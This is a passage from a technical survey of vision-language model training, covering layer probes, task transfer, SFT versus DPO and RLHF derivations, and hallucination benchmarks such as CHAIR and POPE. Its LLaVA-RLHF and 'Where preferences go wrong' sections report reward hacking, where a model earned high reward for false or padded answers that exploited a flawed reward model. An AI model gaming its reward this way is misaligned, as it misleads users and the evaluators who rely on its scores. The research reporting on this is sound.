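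Comparing the two interventions helps distinguish the layers that process the image from those that pass information about it to the text. In OneVision, cutting the flow from image to text in layers 6 to 12 did no harm, but skipping those layers for the visual tokens did. The model was evidently still processing the image in those layers and passed the result to the text later. LLaVA processed the image and passed the result to the text in the same layers.

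The team also used probes, which test what information a layer's vectors contain. They trained a simple classifier on the vector of the prompt's last token. By layer 14 of LLaVA's 32, the classifier could pick the right multiple-choice answer about as often as the full model. For another probe, they used pictures from ten classes and shuffled which letter stood for which class. In the middle layers, about 90% of a picture's nearest neighbors belonged to its own class. In later layers, this share fell below 40%, as the vectors regrouped by the letter the model was about to write.

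These results describe models after tuning. To see what tuning had changed, Palacios and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after it. They gave each model a question with an image, then the same question with a caption in place of the image, and measured how well one set of vectors predicted the layout of the other:

$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_i r_i$$

For each of *N* image prompts, the team found the most similar other image prompt, then looked up its rank *r*<sub>i</sub> among the neighbors of the corresponding caption prompt. With 1,000 prompts, an average rank of 50 gives a Δ of 0.1, and an average rank of 500 gives a Δ of 1, which means the two layouts are unrelated.

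After tuning, Δ fell substantially in the middle layers. An image and a caption with the same content had similar neighbors in those layers, so the language model could process a picture of a dog much as it processes the words for one. The captions still carried somewhat more information than the images, especially in later layers.

As a final test, the team repeated the instruction tuning of two models but updated only some layers of the language model. These are the average scores as a percentage of those after full tuning:

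| Layers updated | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | 98.9% | 100.4% |
| All the others | 93.7% | 98.0% |

Training only the middle layers, which were 11 of the 32 in LLaVA, took 14% less time than full tuning for LLaVA and 24% less for OneVision. Across 18 benchmarks, the middle layers' advantage over the outer layers tended to be larger where models depend more on the image, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

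The middle layers are sufficient for combining vision and language in these two models, as Palacios and colleagues say. But updating only the outer layers preserved 94% and 98% of the performance, so a model can learn most of the task without changing its middle layers. Both versions also trained the connector, which may have contributed to the performance.

One of the seven models, Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, needed no change to its language model. It takes in the image through added layers, and Meta trained only those layers and the encoder. The language model's existing skills were enough once it received visual information in a form it could use. This supports the view that tuning repurposes old abilities. It also shows that tuning changes more than style, because applying what it knows about dogs to a photograph of a dog is a new ability for the model.

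### How one visual task affects others

Because visual tasks share the same layers, training on one can change a model's performance on others. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* for 13 perception tasks from the BLINK benchmark. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on each task separately, using low-rank adaptation and four random seeds, then tested every resulting model on all 13 tasks.

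Raw accuracy is a poor measure here because the tasks differ in difficulty. The team therefore used the share of the remaining gap that training closes, called the perfection gap factor:

$$\text{PGF} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{100 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

A rise from 90% to 93% closes 0.30 of the gap to 100%, while a rise from 40% to 50% closes only 0.17. Small drops from a high score produce large negative values, so a fall from 98% to 97% counts as −0.5.

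Larger models transferred more of what they learned from one task to another. In the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the largest groups of tasks that all helped one another had three or four members. In the 32-billion-parameter model, one group had nine, including counting, judging depth and recognizing art styles. Harmful transfer showed no steady trend with size. In the largest model, four tasks all harmed one another, including forensic detection (telling synthetic images from real ones) and choosing the correct bounding box for an object.

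A task's effect can also depend on the size of the model. In functional correspondence, the model matches points on two objects that serve the same purpose. Training on this task significantly harmed performance on other tasks in the two smaller models, but in the largest model it belonged to the helpful group of nine tasks.

After training on counting objects in still images, the smallest model closed 14% of its gap on counting objects in videos. It also got worse at remembering the order in which objects appeared (a PGF of −0.09), a loss that a developer who tested only counting would have missed.

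Sachdeva and colleagues found that training on low-level tasks, such as relative depth (judging which of two points is closer), helped other tasks most on average. This finding is less secure because the tasks were trained for different numbers of steps, and the team's own check showed that longer training strengthens transfer. The paper's supplement gives a batch size of 16, which works out to about 13,000 steps for relative depth, compared with 100 for forensic detection. The other two low-level tasks also had fairly long runs. Training length can't be the whole explanation, though, because counting had the longest run and didn't stand out for helping other tasks.

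All 13 tasks were multiple-choice, so some of the helpful transfer may come from practice with the format. Format can strongly affect transfer. An older paper, *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), fine-tuned BLIP-2 on 23 source tasks and tested it on others. VQAv2, which has short answers, transferred best on average, and LLaVA's detailed descriptions transferred worst. Long descriptions contain plenty of visual information, but a model that has learned to write paragraphs will do badly on tests that expect one word.

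### What happens to text skills

Visual training also changes how a model handles text alone. The damage is uneven, and knowledge tests can miss it. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) compares six VLMs with the language models they came from. No VLM lost more than 2.3 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, or BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, and three gained.

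Results differed on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase. Scores fell by up to 9.6 points among three pairs with similar attention layers, and by 18.7 points in a pair with another design. The same three pairs lost 7.1 to 9.8 points on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

The study links the size of the loss to whether and how a language model rescales the vectors that its attention layers compare. In two models that rescale these vectors separately for each attention head, scores on grade-school math stayed within 2.1 points of the original scores. Six pairs are too few to confirm the link, since the models also differ in their training data.

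An earlier experiment links the loss of instruction following more closely to fine-tuning itself. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) started from Llama 2-Chat 7B and fine-tuned it on several datasets, including LLaVA's. Every version trained with images followed instructions less accurately than the original. One of the two versions trained on text alone also did worse, so images can't be the only cause. Fine-tuning on new demonstrations can weaken abilities that the demonstrations don't use, as happened to Apertus 1.5 with very long texts.

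Fine-tuning on a narrow set of images can leave a model's knowledge almost unchanged. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on threat-related images to make it safer. Its MMLU score fell from 68.52% to 68.13%, and its MMMU score from 50.56% to 50.11%. These small drops are reassuring about knowledge and reasoning, but the IFEval results suggest that developers should check format-following separately.

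The usual way to preserve the language model's existing skills is to keep text-only examples in the training mixture. Meta went further with Llama-3.2-Vision by leaving the language model's weights unchanged during visual training. This training therefore can't erode those skills, but all visual learning has to happen in the added layers and the encoder.

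## Why imitation cannot tell a better answer from a worse one

Suppose a developer collects demonstrations that answer questions about photographs. Of these, 70% are in style A, which describes the whole scene before answering the question, and 30% are in style B, which answers the question first. Every reader who compares the two prefers B, but the training set doesn't record this preference because each example contains only one answer.

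As the forward-KL derivation showed, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the demonstrators do. The best model under this loss therefore writes in style A 70% of the time, as they do. If it always picks the more probable style, it never writes in style B. Collecting more demonstrations from the same source only makes the model's estimate of the 70% more precise.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. A language model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but it shouldn't assert the misconception in half of its answers about it. To avoid this, training needs a measure of quality that is separate from how often an answer appears in the data.

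### From frequency to reward

A reward is a number that expresses how good an answer is. Preference-based RL usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model after SFT:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *x* is the image and instruction, *r* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward is reliable. This problem has an exact solution:

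$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's weight is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If style B earns a reward 1 higher than style A and *β* is 0.5, B's weight grows by a factor of *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.39, relative to A's. B's weight is then 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22, against 0.70 for A, so the model's use of style B rises from 30% to about 76%.

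Rafailov and colleagues connect rewards to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a reader prefers B to A is σ(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>). If B's reward is 1 higher than A's, readers prefer B in 73% of comparisons.

| Comparisons that B wins | Reward gap | B's share of answers, *β* = 0.5 | B's share of answers, *β* = 1 |
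|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 54% | 41% |
| 73% | 1 | 76% | 54% |
| 88% | 2 | 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 3 | 99% | 90% |

If B wins every comparison, as in the original example, no finite gap fits the data. The estimated gap can grow without limit, and B's share approaches 100% for any *β*.

### What a preference pair adds

A preference pair gives the model a worse answer to move away from. The older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model on them and then run RL against it. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both steps. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

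$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*Z*(*x*) is very hard to calculate, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

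The preferred answer is *y*<sub>w</sub> and the worse one is *y*<sub>l</sub>. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. Each log ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered an answer's probability, and *β* scales that change to give an implied reward. σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that the reader would choose *y*<sub>w</sub>, and the negative logarithm penalizes the model if that probability is low. DPO therefore uses a cross-entropy loss, as SFT does, but trains the model to predict which of two answers is preferred.

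At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. When style B has reached 76%, its log ratio is 0.93 and style A's is −1.07. Half the difference between them is 1, which implies that readers choose B 73% of the time. If readers choose B that often in the data, the average loss is at its minimum.

The gradient has two parts:

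$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

Here *r̂* is the implied reward. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary SFT update on the preferred answer, and the second makes the worse answer less likely. The factor in front starts at half of *β* and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, so pairs it still ranks wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

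For the question about the garage photograph, SFT on the answer "SUV" pushed "car" down the most. DPO on a pair that ranks "SUV" above "bus" instead raises the logit for "SUV" and lowers the one for "bus" by the same amount, while the gradients on the logits for "car" and "van" cancel exactly.

In longer answers, any identical opening cancels in the same way. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) show a pair of answers about a window. Both start by confirming that there are curtains, then one describes a floral pattern and the other calls the curtains white. Part of SFT's update would come from the shared sentence, while DPO's update comes only from the words after the answers diverge.

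A preference pair constrains only the relative probability of its two answers. Suppose training lowers the preferred style B from 30% to 20% and the rejected style A from 70% to 10%, with the remaining 70% going to answers that no one compared. The DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.38, even though the model now gives the preferred answer less often. Some developers guard against this by adding an SFT loss on the preferred answer.

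### A comparison on the same images and questions

Many studies compare a model after SFT with the same model after additional DPO, which leaves open whether more SFT would have worked just as well. Song and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of further training data. (MLLM, the term in their title, is another name for a VLM.)

They combined Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with image encoders from Google's SigLIP2 family. They first gave every model ordinary training on captions and 3.2 million instruction examples. Then, using 20,000 preference pairs from a public dataset, they trained one copy of each model on the preferred answers with SFT and another on the full pairs with DPO. They tested both versions on 16 benchmarks in four groups.

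With the 3-billion-parameter language model and the second-smallest encoder, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on reading text and charts and by 2.4 on vision-centric questions, such as those about counting and depth. It led by only about 0.3 on knowledge questions, which rely more on knowledge already in the language model. DPO also needed less data. In a smaller model, DPO on 3,000 pairs averaged 60.4, while SFT on 40,000 examples averaged 59.5.

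DPO and SFT used the same number of images and questions, but DPO had more information because it also trained on the rejected answers. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work could give SFT the negative examples too. The unequal supervision is needed to test whether comparisons contain useful information that demonstrations lack, but it means the result is only weak evidence about which training formula makes better use of the same information.

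The pairs also came from a dataset built for preference training, in which answers are occasionally long or contain special markers around the model's reasoning. The earlier instruction data consisted mainly of short answers. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with filtered samples of the same size. These are DPO's leads over SFT for the 3-billion-parameter language model with a larger encoder:

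| Preferred answers in the sample | All 16 benchmarks | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | +1.7 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Under 60 words, no reasoning markers | +0.6 | +0.3 | +2.5 | −0.6 |
| Under 30 words | +0.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 | −0.8 |

DPO's lead over SFT on text and charts nearly disappeared when the data was filtered to answers under 30 words. Much of that lead had come from ChartQA, where SFT scored 58.5 and DPO 67.6 with the original mix. After filtering, SFT scored 65.7 and DPO 65.2. The SFT model had probably copied an answer format that suited the benchmark badly, the reverse of InstructBLIP's problem. DPO's vision-centric lead is stronger evidence for the method because it survived the filtering in this model, although it shrank from 2.9 points to 1.3 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

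Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When Song and colleagues raised the share of long or specially marked answers from zero to 80%, SFT's average fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while DPO's stayed stable. DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so if both are long and use the same markers, it does little to teach the model that format. The learning rates may also have contributed. The team used 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for SFT and 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for DPO because they had found that DPO needs smaller steps.

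Most of the "RL" in the paper is DPO, despite the title. The model learns from a fixed set of answers and never receives a score for one it has just written, so this isn't reinforcement learning by the usual definition. Song and colleagues also ran two smaller tests of actual RL. On a task with checkable answers, RL scored 65.9 and SFT scored 62.8. In the other test, RL led by 1.5 points, but its rewards came from a larger model, so the training method wasn't the only difference.

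### The effect on the image encoder

Preference training changed the image encoder as well as the language model's choice of words. Song and colleagues detached the encoder and connector after training, froze them, and trained a simple classifier on their output to recognize objects in ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs. The classifier was 1.83 points more accurate with features from the DPO-trained model than with those from the SFT-trained one, in a comparison using the same encoder and a 3-billion-parameter language model.

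They also tested whether the features show where objects are, by having a small network label each patch of an image with the object it belonged to. DPO again did better than SFT for all six encoders, by 1.08 points for one CLIP model. Maps of the gradients suggest a reason. When the question was about one object, DPO's gradients were concentrated on the relevant part of the image, while SFT's were more scattered. When the request was to describe the whole image, both spread across it. This fits the cancellation of shared text, since a pair of answers that differs only in the curtains' pattern pushes the encoder to change how it represents the curtains.

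Finally, the team built new VLMs around the trained encoders, which they kept frozen. The new model averaged 52.4 with the original version of one SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6 with the version from the SFT-trained model, and 55.6 with the version from the DPO-trained model. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from SFT, which trained the encoder together with a language model and used no preference pairs. DPO's extra point is consistent with the other tests.

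### LLaVA-RLHF, an early system trained on preferences

Researchers began adding preferences to visual instruction tuning soon after LLaVA appeared. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) presented LLaVA-RLHF in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, and they describe the model as the first VLM trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

They started with SFT on LLaVA's conversations and about 122,000 examples converted from human-labeled datasets. The resulting model generated several answers to each of 10,000 held-out prompts, and paid workers compared them in pairs. Workers were to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and consider helpfulness only if the two tied. Collecting the 10,000 preferences cost about $3,000.

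The team then built a reward model from a copy of the SFT model. It outputs a single number for the whole answer instead of predicting the next token, and the team trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss on the workers' choices. The RL stage used tens of thousands of prompts and a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. It had inherited the SFT model's weakness in interpreting images, so it could misinterpret an image in the same way as the model it was scoring. The VLM could then get a high reward for a false answer, known as reward hacking.

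Sun, Shen and colleagues therefore gave the reward model extra facts about each image as text. For ordinary photographs, these were five human-written captions, and for one set of knowledge questions, written explanations of the right answer. The VLM never received these facts. The team also reduced the reward for wrong answers to questions with a known solution. They reduced it for longer answers too, because RL had lengthened the answers and longer ones tended to contain more hallucinations.

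The results below are for VLMs with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 again grades the open answers on LLaVA-Bench. It also rates answers to the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench, which are designed to provoke hallucinations, using a human-written answer to each. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on LLaVA's data | 81.0 | 1.3 | 38.7 |
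| SFT with human-labeled data added | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| The same, then RL with a 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| The same, then RL with a 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| The same, then RL with a 13B reward model, facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

Better demonstrations produced the whole gain on multiple-choice questions, and RL slightly reduced it. RL helped more with open answers, but only with a reward model larger than the VLM. Without the added facts and penalties, RL raised the LLaVA-Bench score by seven points but did not change the hallucination score. Sun, Shen and colleagues attribute this to longer answers that exploited the reward model. The last row changes several things at once, so the supplied facts may not account for all of the improvement in its hallucination score.

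One of the paper's showcase examples shows how detail can be mistaken for quality. The photograph shows an airport sign welcoming visitors to Houston, Texas. The SFT model answered that the photo was taken at the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF placed it in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that the sign gave the airport's name. The paper presents the second answer as more helpful, but the slogan on the sign names only the city, and Houston has more than one airport.

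### Letting a scorer choose the demonstrations

The main objection to the 70/30 example is that no careful developer would train on those demonstrations unfiltered. If readers prefer style B, the developer can have someone select the B answers and run ordinary SFT on those. The loss still doesn't measure quality, but it doesn't need to, because the person selecting the answers has already judged it.

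A common version of this is best-of-*n* sampling. A model writes *n* answers to each prompt, a scorer picks the best, and the model trains on that one. If the scorer always ranks style B above style A, the selected answer is in style A only when all *n* samples are. The share of B in the new training set is

$$P(B) = 1 - 0.7^{\,n}$$

With two samples this is 51%, with four 76% and with eight 94%. SFT on the best of four answers therefore reaches the same 76% as the reward-trained optimum with a gap of 1 and *β* = 0.5. A second round of best-of-four SFT from this model brings style B to 99.7%. Rejection sampling is similar but keeps every answer that passes a test.

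The agreement isn't entirely a coincidence of the chosen numbers. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a proof, following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, that SFT on filtered answers maximizes a lower bound on an RL objective. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is good and 0 otherwise, and the answers come from a reference model. Because *u* ≥ 1 + log *u* for every positive number *u*,

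$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ good}]\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(1 + \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\mathbb{1}[y \text{ good}]\right]$$

The left side is the trained model's expected reward if the reference model can produce every answer the trained model gives. Training can change only one part of the right side, log *p*<sub>θ</sub> for good answers, which is the SFT objective. In the running example, where only style B counts as good, both sides equal 0.30 at the start. For a model that always writes in style B, the expected reward is 1 and the bound is 0.66. The bound loosens as the model moves away from the source of its data, which is one reason to sample fresh answers between rounds.

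A filter that only accepts or rejects answers treats a passable answer the same as an excellent one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a graded alternative for text models that multiplies each answer's SFT loss by its reward and leaves out answers without a positive reward. If 70% of the demonstrations used style A and earned a reward of 1, and 30% used style B and earned a reward of 3, the styles' total weights would be 0.7 and 0.9. The model that minimizes the weighted loss would then write in style B 56% of the time. Ordinary SFT is the special case in which every demonstration has a reward of 1. Leaving out bad answers also keeps training stable, because pushing their probability down can continue without limit and ruin the model.

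SFT can produce the preferred behavior if the training data already reflects a judgment about which answers are better. Qwen3-VL's developers applied such a judgment by filtering answers with reward models. But SFT loses most of the information in the discarded answers. If one of four samples is good and the other three invent an object, the model trains only on the good one and learns nothing specific about the invented object. DPO could turn the same four samples into three pairs, each contrasting the good answer with a bad one.

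How much this matters in practice is less certain. *Agent Q* (2024), a study of text-based agents, reports that SFT on filtered answers is simple and fairly successful but tends to do worse than RL and its alternatives, particularly in reasoning, and its own experiments largely agreed. Sun, Shen and colleagues tested filtering directly on VLMs, using their reward model to remove 70%, 50% or 30% of LLaVA's demonstrations and training on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were 81.2, 81.5 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 for the full set, and results on three other benchmarks hardly changed. RL starting from the model trained on the full set, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, reached 85.4.

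They give two possible explanations, the lack of negative feedback and the weakness of their reward model. A third is the design of the test. LLaVA's data has one answer per question, so the filter could remove a poor demonstration but not replace it with a better answer to the same question. Best-of-*n* sampling makes that replacement, but the experiment didn't try it. The result is therefore good evidence that a scorer can't do much with a fixed set of single answers, but weak evidence against SFT on well-chosen answers.

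### Where preferences go wrong

Preference training can teach a model to score well without getting better at the task the score was meant to measure, as LLaVA-RLHF's longer answers show. SFT would have the same fault if LLaVA-RLHF's reward model chose the demonstrations.

DPO can also learn too much from easy comparisons. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DA-DPO* with about 180,000 automatically generated pairs. The dataset's developers had created the rejected answers by weakening a VLM's access to the image or asking a language model to insert errors. Many of these answers are obviously wrong, so a model can rank the pair correctly without using much detail from the image.

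Qiu and colleagues sorted held-out pairs into four groups by difficulty and followed the implied rewards during training. Rewards for the easiest pairs rose quickly, while those for the hardest stayed behind. Some lag is to be expected with any method, because hard pairs are hard. The scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B on broader tests are more troubling:

| Benchmark | Before preference training | Standard DPO | DA-DPO |
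|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, responses with a hallucination (lower is better) | 36.4% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| GQA, visual reasoning | 62.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| SEED-Bench, image understanding | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |

Standard DPO made the model better at open conversation, as measured by LLaVA-Bench, but much worse at answering questions about what is in a picture. A developer who checked only LLaVA-Bench would have missed the decline.

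DA-DPO, the method that Qiu and colleagues propose, estimates the difficulty of each pair with two existing models. CLIP measures how much better the preferred answer matches the image, and a VLM measures how much more probable it finds that answer. A large difference marks an easy pair. The method combines the two estimates into a factor between 1 and 2, with higher values for easier pairs, and multiplies the difference in implied rewards by it:

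$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\hat\beta\,(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\right)$$

At first this gives an easy pair a larger gradient than a hard one, but the easy pair's gradient also shrinks sooner. For the two extreme values of the factor, it drops below the hard pair's once the reward gap passes about 0.9. The model then stops updating to fit comparisons it has already learned.

Simply deleting easy pairs worked less well. With half of them gone, the GQA score recovered to 56.3, but the SEED-Bench score fell further, to 52.2. Qiu and colleagues think deletion removes useful variety along with the redundant pairs.

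The damage from standard DPO also depends on the preference data. When the team used 10,000 of the human comparisons collected for LLaVA-RLHF, the GQA score fell only from 62.0 to 60.7. The smaller number of pairs may matter as much as the human judgments. In Song and colleagues' experiments, DPO's average score rose slightly up to 60,000 pairs, then dropped to 54.7 at 150,000, below what SFT achieved with 20,000 examples. They kept the learning rate and other settings fixed, and suggest that retuning them might prevent some of the decline.

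The hardest pairs are not always the most useful either. When Qiu and colleagues trained separate models on each quarter of the data, the quarter with the smallest differences generally reduced hallucinations less than the quarter with the next-smallest. Some "rejected" answers in the smallest-difference quarter were correct, so DPO trained the model to avoid true statements about the image.

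## Why imitation does not ensure that answers match the image

A caption can repeat its demonstration almost word for word and still name the wrong object. Suppose the demonstration has 40 tokens, one of which names the main object in the picture. Model A gives each of the other 39 tokens a probability of 0.9 but gives the correct object only 0.05. Model B gives all 40 tokens 0.8. Their mean losses are

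$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac{39\log 0.9 + \log 0.05}{40} = 0.178, \qquad \mathcal{L}_B = -\log 0.8 = 0.223$$

Model A has the lower loss. But if the other 95% of its probability at that position goes to wrong objects, Model A names a wrong object 19 times out of 20, while Model B names the correct one four times out of five. Model A's loss would stay lower until its probability for the correct object fell to about 0.8%.

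Training does penalize the mistake. The gradient on the correct object's logit is −0.95, compared with −0.1 for each of the other 39 words in the caption, but the object still accounts for only about a fifth of the total gradient magnitude. Raising the object's probability from 0.05 to 0.5 would lower the mean loss by 0.058, as much as raising every other word's probability from 0.90 to 0.955. When the object is hard to identify, the model can therefore keep lowering its loss by predicting the phrasing better.

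### How researchers measure faithfulness

Faithfulness is the agreement between what an answer says and what its image shows. For captions, a common measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the objects in a caption with a list of the objects in the image:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

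Suppose one caption of LLaVA's garage photograph mentions a person, a car, a suitcase, a backpack and a bench, but there is no bench. Another caption mentions only a car. One of the six object mentions is wrong, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 17%. One of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 50%.

The shorter caption gets a perfect score while leaving out nearly everything. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticizes CHAIR for this bias towards short captions and for results that vary with the wording of the request. CHAIR also covers only the objects on its list, usually the 80 COCO categories, so a wrong color or a misread sign doesn't affect the score.

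The same paper introduced POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions. It uses 500 images from each of three datasets, with six questions per image in each of three settings. Half of the questions are about objects that are in the image.

The settings differ in how they choose the absent objects for the other half. The random setting draws them from the whole list, and the popular setting uses the most common objects. The adversarial setting uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, so a photograph of a keyboard and a screen might come with a question about a computer mouse. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes this setting as the hardest because it targets the model's language prior, meaning the answer the model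 would give from the text alone.

A model that always says yes has an accuracy of 50% on POPE, but its F1 score looks better. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of present objects that the model confirms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.667$$

MultiModal-GPT, a 2023 model, got exactly this score in the adversarial setting by answering "yes" to every question. F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the share of "yes" answers.

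POPE also no longer separates models well. *V-GIFT* (2026), a paper on improving visual instruction tuning, reports POPE scores of 87.0 for LLaVA-1.5 and 88.6 for the more recent OneVision-1.5-4B. On BLINK, a broader test, the same models scored 38.2 and 48.8. A model that correctly answers questions about single objects may still invent objects in a long description, where it chooses what to mention.

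Neither CHAIR nor POPE reveals whether the model used the picture. To test this, researchers compare the probability of an answer *y* with and without the image:

$$\Delta(y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid X_v, X_q) - \log p_\theta(y \mid X_q)$$

If a model assigns "yellow" a probability of 0.95 when given only a question about a banana, and 0.99 when also given the image, Δ is only 0.04, but the answer may still be correct. If the model misreads the image and becomes confident that the banana is green, Δ for "green" is large and the answer is false. Δ measures how much the model relies on the image, so the answer's accuracy must be checked separately.

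### Training questions that need no image

Liu and colleagues tested a text-only GPT-4 alongside LLaVA on ScienceQA. Without the images, GPT-4 correctly answered 70.75% of the questions that came with one. When they let it settle disagreements between its own answers and LLaVA's, accuracy on the questions with images rose from 88.00% to 88.99%. They explain that some of these questions don't need their images. Guessing must also have helped, since the questions are multiple-choice.

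Such examples give a model little reason to use the image during training. The most that the image can lower the expected loss is

$$H(Y \mid X_q) - H(Y \mid X_q, X_v)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer *Y* given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given both the question and the image. Suppose that "yellow" is the right answer to a question about a banana's color in 95% of the training examples and "green" in the other 5%. A model that ignores the images can reach an average loss of 0.20, so using them can lower the loss by at most 0.20. For a question with four equally likely answers, using the image can lower the loss by up to log 4, or 1.39.

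*V-GIFT* proposes that training on too many guessable questions is a central cause of VLMs' weak visual perception. The paper's method, also named V-GIFT, adds tasks whose answers the text can't reveal:

- The program rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the model has to give the angle.
- It turns a photograph gray, marks several points and lists their original colors in random order. The model matches each point to its color.
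- It marks a point on an object in one image and three candidates in another, and the model picks the candidate that corresponds.

A program generates the answers, so nobody has to label anything, and the model trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss. The developers added these tasks to the usual instruction data, in amounts equal to 10% of that data for LLaVA-1.5 and 3% for OneVision-1.5. The table shows scores without and with them:

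| Model | POPE | CV-Bench 2D | MMStar | BLINK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-7B | 87.0, 87.2 | 55.9, 58.5 | 33.5, 34.6 | 38.2, 37.8 | 53.6, 54.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2, 87.7 | 61.1, 62.2 | 42.7, 43.2 | 40.1, 41.8 | 57.8, 58.7 |
| OneVision-1.5-4B | 88.6, 88.7 | 70.0, 70.9 | 55.3, 55.4 | 48.8, 52.5 | 65.7, 66.9 |

The average gains are about one point. Longer training doesn't explain them, at least for OneVision-1.5, whose average was 65.6 when the developers instead added 3% more of the ordinary instruction data. However, the chosen amounts gave the best results on these same benchmarks, so the reported gains may be slightly overstated.

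The evidence that the new tasks reduce reliance on language priors is weaker. One measure of how much the image contributes rose from 0.1238 to 0.1368 on CV-Bench 2D, but only from 0.1426 to 0.1430 on MMStar. On a benchmark built to test language priors, OneVision-1.5's accuracy rose from 43.0 to 43.6. POPE scores barely changed. The tasks may help by giving the models practice in spatial and color perception, whether or not language priors were limiting their performance.

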